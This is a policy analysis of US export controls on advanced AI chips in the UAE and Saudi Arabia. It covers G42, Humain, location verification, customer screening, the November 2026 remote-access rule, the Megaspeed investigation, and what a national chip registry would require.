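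A chip that does not respond to a location check may be stolen, broken or switched off. To interpret a missing response, the checker needs a list of the chips that should respond and where each is allowed to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore recommends combining signal timing with measures such as a central chip registry.

Feldgoise and his colleagues also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario, although the researchers still consider inspections useful for following up. If G42 ran the timing servers itself, outsiders would still have to trust the results it reported.

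### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether they are at authorized locations. Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

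Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. Core42 and Humain both seem to qualify as non-US neoclouds, though Core42 might no longer qualify after becoming a US company. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says the data could also help US government audits. Nvidia would then hold further records about Gulf chips, outside the host state's control.

Nvidia could withdraw its requirement, but the Chip Security Act would make a similar one law. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances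 in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The bill had not passed as of December 4, so there was still no legal requirement.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

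The committee's version would give Commerce up to a year to require a way of detecting diversion for any covered chip that is exported. The passage, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), does not mention licenses, so on its face it would apply to license-free shipments to G42. Commerce could choose from several methods, including signal timing and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a company could move incriminating items before the auditors arrived. The objection is fair, although Commerce could make the visits unannounced.

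Another option could produce an actual count of chips, but no independent party would do the counting. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow a company headquartered in the United States to certify that all its chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that the company kept secure control of them. Under such a provision, Microsoft might certify its chips in Abu Dhabi. G42 might be able to do the same if it moved its headquarters to the United States.

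The bill would not require chips to shut down if moved. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause ruling out any requirement for a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The law could therefore help BIS find a missing chip, but someone would still have to recover it.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The full terms of the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, Microsoft's security contract with G42, are not public, but press reports cited by the CSIS researchers describe some conditions of the companies' 2024 deal. G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. These terms restrict what G42 may do with the technology, while most of the RTE's published controls concern who can access it.

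Microsoft is better able to check than most outside auditors because it operates the data centers that hold its chips and can count them itself. The same press reports say that US Defense Department contractors audit Microsoft-operated G42 data centers for security weaknesses. But Microsoft also has a financial interest in G42 as an investor, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). Microsoft's knowledge of its own sites also doesn't cover the chips that G42 holds for OpenAI or other customers.

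### Humain's security commitments

The terms of Humain's approval are unpublished, so it is not publicly known whether they restrict Chinese equipment. Al Otaiba described the RTE as a system for approved UAE organizations, so it does not cover Humain, a Saudi company. G42 hopes its new framework will become a blueprint for other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, but this does not oblige Humain to adopt it.

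Chinese equipment in Saudi Arabia is a natural concern for US officials. CSIS researchers noted the kingdom's growing joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime, and a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI. If Humain promised to avoid Chinese suppliers, an auditor could check the promise against its purchase records, as at G42.

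## Customer screening and the renting of computing power

Cloud companies normally serve their customers through remote access, in which customers use the chips over a network and no hardware moves. An inspector could therefore find all 35,000 chips in a Gulf data center, each with the right serial number, while a company in Shanghai was using several thousand of them.

The company running the data center (the operator) can find out who is using the chips through customer screening, or "know your customer" (KYC) checks. It needs to establish four things:

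- **Identity:** which company is really behind the account.
- **Ultimate parent:** which company is at the top of the chain of ownership, because US rules on Chinese companies also cover their foreign subsidiaries.
- **Location:** where the customer has its headquarters and where its staff log in from.
- **Purpose:** what the customer wants the computing power for.

Incorporation papers and ownership registers help with the first two. Network addresses give some evidence of location, although a customer can disguise them. Purpose is the hardest to check, because the operator often has little evidence beyond the customer's description. Any of the four can also change after the customer signs the contract.

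### The January 2026 screening clause

BIS has published its screening terms for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China, unlike the terms for G42 and Humain. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for these sales with case-by-case review if the exporter meets certain conditions, several of which concern remote access.

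The exporter must confirm that no military user or company on certain US restricted lists will get remote access to the chips. It must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. It must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, and will not give restricted parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

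The clause covers all four facts to some extent, but it has gaps. In its introduction to the rule, BIS calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the regulation itself requires only a description of them. The list contains "intended" users, so it shows who the buyer expected to serve at the time of the application. The clause sets no date for updating it. A shell company in Dubai would belong on the list only if someone had already discovered its Chinese parent. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of the certification, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

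G42's terms may not be the same. In sales to China, BIS expects Chinese customers and wants to exclude the military ones. In the Gulf, it is probably more concerned about Chinese use of any kind. But the clause shows that BIS can write a customer list into the conditions for a sale, and that it relies on the exporter to collect the names from the buyer.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

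Since November 19, 2026, a rule in section 744.24 of the export regulations has covered remote access directly. The rule applies worldwide and, on its face, covers the approved entities in the UAE, which no longer need a license just to receive chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

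An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and they treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of it, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. But an exporter that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may not have knowledge in this sense.

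"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). Operators must add together the computing power that these customers can use across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer with 300 H100s at each of three linked sites therefore has 900 under the rule. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

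The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data center buys chips to serve Emirati hospitals and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company. According to BIS, whoever makes that transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a license, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

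BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A customer's purpose therefore matters legally as well as for security. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for recommendations without the operator needing a license, but the operator would need one if the retailer used them to train a general-purpose model. The operator would have to know how the retailer was using the chips.

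### How much computing power the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several levels of precision, the highest result counts. Nvidia's specifications list about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 and about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the GB300, both excluding the speedup from skipping zeros. In the regulations' instructions for license applications, reproduced by CustomsMobile, total TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPP.

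| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 15,000 |
| Bits per operation | 8 | 4 |
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 60,000 |
| Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP | about 758 | 200 |
| Share of a site with 35,000 such chips | 2.2% | 0.6% |

A site with 35,000 GB300s has about 2.1 billion TPP, so a Chinese customer would reach the threshold with about 0.6% of that capacity, or fewer than three racks of 72. Even if BIS used the GB300's 8-bit performance, the customer would need only 300 chips, or 0.9%. An operator could easily overlook a customer of that size in its total power use, so it would have to look at individual accounts.

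The threshold is lower than under earlier US policy. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule treated shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient as posing no significant national security risk. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold, although the earlier limit applied to delivered chips and the new one applies to access.

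TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once rather than how much it uses in total. A customer that rents 1,600 H100s for one week exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 20 times as much computing.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each of an operator's Chinese customers or to all of them together. BIS's notice describes the computing power as going to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. If the limit applies to each customer, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same site, but if it applies to the total, the second company would put the operator over. Either way, the operator needs to record who each customer is and how many chips it can use.

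### Subsidiaries, resellers and subtenants

A Gulf subsidiary of a Chinese company is the easiest of the hard cases to decide on paper. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. The November rule applies the same test, based on headquarters and ultimate parent, to the renting of computing power. A company in Riyadh with a parent in Shenzhen therefore counts as Chinese under both. The May guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

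Finding the parent company can be harder. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever they operate. But tracing ownership doesn't always lead to a parent company. A Chinese entrepreneur living in Dubai might personally own a company headquartered there. The license requirement probably would not cover that company unless someone was actually running it from China, even though BIS expects data centers to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned.

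Resellers rent computing power in bulk and sell it to their own customers. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so using a reseller does not remove the need for a license, but it does make the facts harder to discover. Suppose three resellers each rent H100s from the same Abu Dhabi data center, and each passes 300 of them on to the same Chinese company. The company rents 900 in total, which is over the threshold, but each reseller knows about only 300. The data center's operator sees three customers, none of them Chinese, and could work out the total only if its contracts required the resellers to name their customers.

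A tenant that sublets creates a similar problem, but later. An operator might properly screen an Emirati start-up and approve it for its own work, but a year later the start-up might run short of money and rent its unused chips to a Chinese developer. This is a change of use, and the start-up may be the "other party making the transfer" that needs the license. The operator may not know about the sublet. Even if it banned subletting in the contract, it would have to watch for signs that someone else was using the account, such as logins from new places or a sudden change in the pattern of work. A yearly questionnaire probably would not be enough, because the start-up has a reason to hide the arrangement.

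### Whether a cloud tenant is an end user

An end user receives an exported item and uses it. A cloud tenant uses the chips but never receives them, so on the ordinary reading the end user of a chip in Abu Dhabi is the company that holds it, and the tenant is buying a service.

BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Wiley, which published that analysis, says that before November 2026 US export controls therefore did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a license. It reads the new rule as narrowing BIS's position without entirely reversing it.

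The January 2026 clause uses the term "remote end users" for people who rent chips, but only in its disclosure requirements for exporters. The November rule does not change the definition of an end user, but it treats renting chips to certain companies as a use that requires a license. That requirement does not apply below the threshold.

The November rule also includes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the old opinions may therefore disagree with BIS about whether its past services were lawful.

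The definition of "end user" affects what a record of end users would contain. If G42 had to report just the end users of its chips, it could name only its own subsidiary, Core42. A government that wants the names of tenants has to ask for them specifically, as BIS did when it required a list of current customers in its 2024 program for pre-approved data centers.

### The Megaspeed case

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in breach of US rules, though the allegation remains unproven. Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

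The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement in November 2026. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US agents made an on-site check and interviewed one of Megaspeed's executives. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) reports that the statement announced no charges and did not specify the number of chips.

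Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". The US government has not endorsed either account, and its criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

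Bloomberg's reporting casts doubt on the checks themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes three of its findings:

- Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company.
- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and the count was 50,000 too low.
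- Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Nvidia says the ban is still in place, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the two operators.

None of this proves that chips reached China. The Malaysian imports may have been lawful, because BIS did not require licenses for most buyers in Malaysia until November 2026. But a license would have been necessary if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, which is the kind of fact that screening is supposed to establish.

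If Bloomberg's figures are right, Nvidia's checks had serious weaknesses whether or not Megaspeed broke the law. Nvidia knew its customer's name but lacked a full record of what Megaspeed had bought, because many of the chips went through intermediaries. The "no sell" list also apparently failed to keep new chips from reaching Megaspeed. A cloud operator with resellers could have the same problem. It might close a Chinese company's account but continue to serve that company through someone else's account.

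### Whether a host government could screen customers itself

The governments of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have information that a cloud company lacks. They can look up the owners of locally registered companies and compare customs, immigration and banking records. If G42 asked whether a Dubai company had a Chinese parent, an Emirati agency might well give a better answer than a commercial screening service. In the Megaspeed case, records of imports into the host country revealed chips that the supplier's ban should have stopped.

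These records don't show who is renting chips. A customer in Singapore or London may have no company, staff or bank account in the Gulf. A government could monitor the data center's network traffic, but if the traffic were encrypted, it would mostly see data going to and from foreign addresses. A customer can also upload its training data once and then use thousands of chips for weeks with fairly little traffic. From outside the data center, the government could not work out how many chips the customer had, or whether it was training a model or recommending products to shoppers.

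So the host government would need at least part of the operator's customer records. It could begin with each customer's name and ultimate parent company, the dates of the contract and the largest number of chips the customer could use at once. It would not need the customer's data or models for this. It could instead send the operator a list of prohibited companies and ask for matches, but it would have to trust the operator to answer honestly and to recognize a subsidiary under a different name.

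With such records from every operator, a national authority could also see when a customer rents from several operators at once, which no single operator can see. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centers, for a total of 3,500. Each contract would be below the US threshold, and the November rule would apparently not add them together because the data centers are not linked. The arrangement might be legal, but a government that wanted to know about it would have to combine the five customer lists.

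Host states can take part in checks without running a full screening system. US officials made the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The November rule gives other governments a reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower standing in the export control system. If the United States accused the UAE or Saudi Arabia of tolerating evasion, the accused government would have difficulty answering without its operators' customer lists.

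## What happened to the conditions when UAE buyers no longer needed a license

BIS writes its conditions into licenses, so it loses its usual means of imposing them when a buyer's suppliers no longer need a license. Suppliers to the largest buyers in the UAE stopped needing licenses on July 10, 2026, when the rule on "enhanced favorable treatment" for the country took effect.

### Who can receive chips without a license

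The rule moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about weapons proliferation and into a group made up mostly of US allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion.

Most buyers in countries outside the restricted groups could already receive advanced AI chips without a license. In the UAE, however, BIS kept enforcing the license requirement and exempted only recipients on a new list of approved entities, according to the law firm Covington.

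| Recipient in the UAE | License needed? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies, contractors and grantees are not covered |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
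| Other buyers | Yes | They can apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the shipment) and all end users are on the list. If Core42 buys 10,000 GB300s for its own data center, the seller needs no license. If Core42 orders them for an unlisted Emirati bank to install and run, the seller needs a license because the bank is an end user. If Core42 later hands some of its racks to the bank, that transfer within the UAE also needs a license. But the bank can rent the same chips from Core42 without being on the list, because a cloud tenant is not an end user on the ordinary reading. If tenants did count, the exemption would be of little use to a cloud company.

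The American companies' approval extends to their subsidiaries, but the entry for G42 names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds data centers, is therefore probably not approved to receive chips itself, although it may not need approval if Core42 or Microsoft holds the chips in Khazna's buildings.

For the most powerful chips, Covington explains, BIS relied on a worldwide license requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, whose regulations BIS rescinded in November 2026. For somewhat weaker chips, the July rule named the UAE in the license requirement. Unapproved buyers almost certainly still need licenses for both, since BIS would have little reason to control only the weaker chips.

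### How a company joins the list

A company applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. Within 30 days of receiving the request, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to approve the company and for which goods, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant and, if the company is approved, to start adding it to the list. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which can review ordinary license applications.

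The rule also sets no specific test for chip buyers. For a separate license exception covering military and other sensitive goods, BIS says it will weigh an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", and it may well do the same for chips.

BIS's 2024 program for data centers approves particular sites and requires regular reports. The July list instead leaves G42's and Core42's addresses blank, and a note allows deliveries to any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers to a license exception that neither company can use, so BIS may have worded it badly. The Secretary decides the scope of each new approval and might be able to include a reporting duty, but the entries for G42 and Core42 contain none.

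### What still binds G42

The Federal Register text does not require G42 to secure its chips, screen its customers or report to BIS. It also does not limit the number of chips, whereas the November 2025 approval had a ceiling of 35,000 GB300-equivalents. The wider partnership reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, according to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*.

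The rule neither cancels nor preserves the conditions on earlier licenses for chips already in the UAE. One reason to think the conditions still apply is that they were part of the permission to export those chips. But BIS would now let the same company receive an identical chip with no conditions. Under the 2024 program, conditions lapse when chips no longer need a license for a destination. That is only a loose precedent, because chips sent to the UAE still need a license unless the recipient is exempt. G42's licenses may determine whether the conditions still apply, but they are unpublished.

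Even if the old conditions survive, they cover a shrinking share of G42's chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a "first batch", of unknown size, had reached the company before the rule changed. Sellers with undelivered chips for G42 have a reason to avoid needing a license, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to assess whether they can do so by restructuring existing licensed shipments and pending applications.

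Suppose G42 received 20,000 chips under license and later adds 80,000 without one. If the old reporting duty continues, G42 would report only a fifth of its chips to BIS. It would need serial numbers to tell which fifth, because the licensed and unlicensed chips could be the same model in neighboring racks. An inspector who counted 99,000 chips could not tell from the count alone whether G42 had a duty to report any of the missing 1,000.

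US regulations still require exporters to keep records of their shipments for five years. They also generally require an electronic export filing for goods leaving the United States, but this doesn't apply to a server assembled in Taiwan and sent straight to Abu Dhabi. Both the records and the filings cover only deliveries.

As the law firm Steptoe warns exporters, approval also does not override the license requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which depend on who will use an item and for what. The license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent therefore still applies. According to Covington, a seller also needs a license if it knows that the chips will train AI models for Chinese parties for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

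The November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies is section 744.24, so it is also in part 744 and very probably applies to G42 and the other approved entities. The July sentence on part 744 comes from BIS's explanation, not the regulation itself, but the structure of the regulations supports the same conclusion. The exemption removes a license requirement in part 742, and section 744.24 is a separate requirement.

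This partly answers an objection that Just Security raised in August. It argued that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, because those limits had been conditions of licenses that no longer applied. For chips shipped without a license, that was largely right for the 132 days until the November rule took effect. Since then, G42 has again needed permission to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, equivalent to about 200 GB300s. But the November rule does not bar G42 from serving Chinese companies below the threshold or require it to send BIS a list of its remaining customers, as a license condition could have done.

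BIS therefore has to discover violations through investigations, tips or on-site checks. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the agency's chief considers enforcement understaffed.

BIS presented the exemption as consistent with the May 2025 framework between the US and UAE governments. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also links the two. When BIS announced the rule, it said the UAE had reaffirmed the framework's investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure, but it mentioned no new promise on security or reporting. Just Security concludes that the UAE "appears to have made no new security commitments". That fits the published record, although the full framework could contain terms that neither government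 has described.

After the March 2026 talks, the State Department promised chip access "with demonstrable security compliance", which is the closest thing to a continuing condition. The department also said the two governments would deepen technical exchanges on export controls and investment screening, according to Bloomberg Government. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the framework a global security benchmark. If G42 fell short of that benchmark, the United States could complain to Abu Dhabi or take the company off the list, but it could not fine G42 for breaking an agreement between two states.

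G42 can keep its security controls and continue reporting to Washington even without a license. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that the company had agreed to build its common operating picture, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. That agreement may be more than a voluntary promise if G42 made it in writing with the US government, but no such document is public. Microsoft's security contract with G42 presumably still binds both companies, because the July rule does not affect private contracts.

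### The April 2027 deadline

The rule describes the deadline in two places, which differ slightly. A note in the list says that the approval of G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire" on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention ownership. BIS's introduction adds that if the companies have not become "U.S. companies" by that date, they must go through the application process to keep their status. Read literally, a change of ownership would not stop the approval from expiring unless BIS also issued a notice. Covington instead reads the two passages together to mean that the approval will not expire if the companies become American. Egan and colleagues give the date as April 10, but both passages give April 6, which is 270 days after the rule took effect.

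BIS does not define "U.S. companies". The term could mean companies incorporated in the United States, headquartered there or owned by Americans. A new Delaware company with an Emirati parent would meet only the first test. BIS looks at headquarters and ultimate parents when it decides whether a company is Chinese, so it might do the same here. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Majority US ownership would be a stricter test than incorporation.

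On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of the report, the options included an American majority shareholder or a new US entity, and G42 had not made a final decision. The company declined to comment. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to Century Financial's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. Neither G42 nor BIS appears to have announced a sale or an extension by early December, four months before the deadline.

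If G42 were sold, its treatment could depend as much on who bought it as on the buyer's nationality. If one of the eight American companies on the list bought control, G42 would become its subsidiary and would seem to qualify under that company's approval, which has no expiry date. If an American investment fund bought control instead, G42 would still need a notice or a new approval, because the fund is not on the list. G42 could also remain Emirati and apply through the 30-day process, since the rule does not require American ownership for approval.

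Until April, the deadline gives BIS back some of the leverage it gave up with the licenses. G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus and cannot easily finance it on nine months of guaranteed supply, so it has good reason to answer Washington's questions even when no rule requires it to. If the approval lapses, BIS could make new licenses conditional on a full account of G42's chips, including those that arrived without a license. With an American owner, G42 would have a permanent supply and less to fear from a refusal, but BIS could investigate and fine its US parent company.

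### Critics of the rule and Core42's reply

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked the decision the day BIS announced it. She called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. The same report says MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family.

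Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee have counted at least ten policy actions favorable to the UAE since an Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected a similar suggestion at the February hearing. He said it assumed that the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have had, but that the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that no one involved has been found to have acted improperly.

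Warren's demand for testimony also matters in practice because sales to approved entities produce no license applications, and perhaps no company reports, for congressional committees to request. Congress therefore depends more on what officials are willing to tell it. BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year across all kinds of goods, but a single application can cover thousands of chips.

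Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied to the critics in July, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate", and the company said the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, Al Kaissi emphasized a "verified and viable trusted control regime", which the council links to export controls, cybersecurity, physical security and practical compliance.

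Core42 may be right that its data centers will be no less secure than before. It has kept its controls, as far as anyone has reported, and it needs Washington's goodwill. But the critics' main complaint is that BIS has lost authority. Before July, BIS could punish G42's suppliers, and perhaps G42 itself, for breaking a security or reporting condition. It has no such condition to enforce for chips that arrive without a license.

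### Humain and the Saudi contrast

Saudi Arabia did not receive the UAE's new status. Humain's suppliers still need licenses, and BIS can attach conditions to each license. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, so its reporting requirements probably already apply to working hardware. The American companies' exemption also applies only in the UAE, so Microsoft needs a license to receive chips in Riyadh but not in Abu Dhabi.

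In November 2025, Commerce set the same ceiling for G42 and Humain and described the conditions for both in the same two sentences. Eight months later, only Humain still had a ceiling. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, points to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran. BIS also praised the UAE's export control system, and the UAE had promised matching investments in American data centers, for which the Saudi agreement has no equivalent. Nothing published suggests that Humain had handled its chips less carefully than G42.

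The United States may therefore have better records of Humain's chips than of G42's, even though G42 can buy as many as it can afford. The two companies also have different reasons to seek outside investors. An adviser quoted by Century Financial said a stock market listing could help Humain diversify its funding, while G42's possible sale is partly meant to keep its access to chips. BIS has not publicly offered Humain license-free access in return for American ownership.

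Just Security doubts that the United States can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both countries to seek a similar arrangement. If Saudi Arabia gets one, Humain's reporting requirements could end the same way, unless BIS writes them into the exemption.

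## What an independent national registry would require, and what the two states have

A chip record that the UAE kept under its own law would have survived the rule change of July 2026, because it would not have depended on a US license. To count as a national compute registry, such a record would have to pass six tests:

1. Anyone who holds advanced AI chips has a legal duty to declare them and to report later changes.
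2. The duty covers every large holder and every make of chip, including secondhand chips and chips from Chinese suppliers.
3. The authority that keeps the record does not answer to the companies that declare chips to it.
4. Its inspectors can enter a data center and compare the chips there with the declaration.
5. The penalties for a false or missing declaration are large enough to worry a company that spends billions on chips.
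6. The state keeps each chip's record for as long as the chip exists, whatever happens to the supplier's license.

### How a registry differs from the records that already exist

A company in Riyadh might import 1,000 H100s under a US license and 200 AI chips from a Chinese supplier. It might later sell 300 of the H100s to a local bank and scrap another 50.

| Record | What it would probably contain |
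|---|---|
| The company's asset list | The 850 chips it still has |
| Customs records | 1,200 chips arriving |
| Data center permit | The building, its operator and its power supply |
| US license file | 1,000 H100s shipped, plus any later reports the license requires |
| National registry | 1,150 chips still in the country, divided between the company and the bank, with proof that 50 no longer exist |

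Inspectors need to know how many chips are at a site today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS's license applications and export filings show only cumulative shipments. US recordkeeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, although BIS's 2024 program for pre-approved data centers does.

The sale to the bank is the easiest event to miss, because the chips don't cross a border. A registry would record it most reliably if both the company and the bank had to report it. If the company declared a sale of 300 chips and the bank declared a purchase of 280, the authority would know to ask them about the other 20.

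A registry doesn't need to include every graphics card in a university laboratory, but any minimum gives owners a reason to stay below it. If the law exempted holders of fewer than 100 chips, 50 shell companies with 99 each could keep 4,950 chips out of the registry. The authority would therefore have to combine the holdings of companies with the same owner.

The UAE's armed forces no longer need a US license to receive AI chips. If an Emirati registry also left out the armed forces, as a defense ministry would probably ask, their chips might appear in neither country's records.

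Inspectors also need the right to test chips, not just look at them. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Super Micro smuggling case, in which the defendants allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, examine the labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works.

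### What published proposals would record

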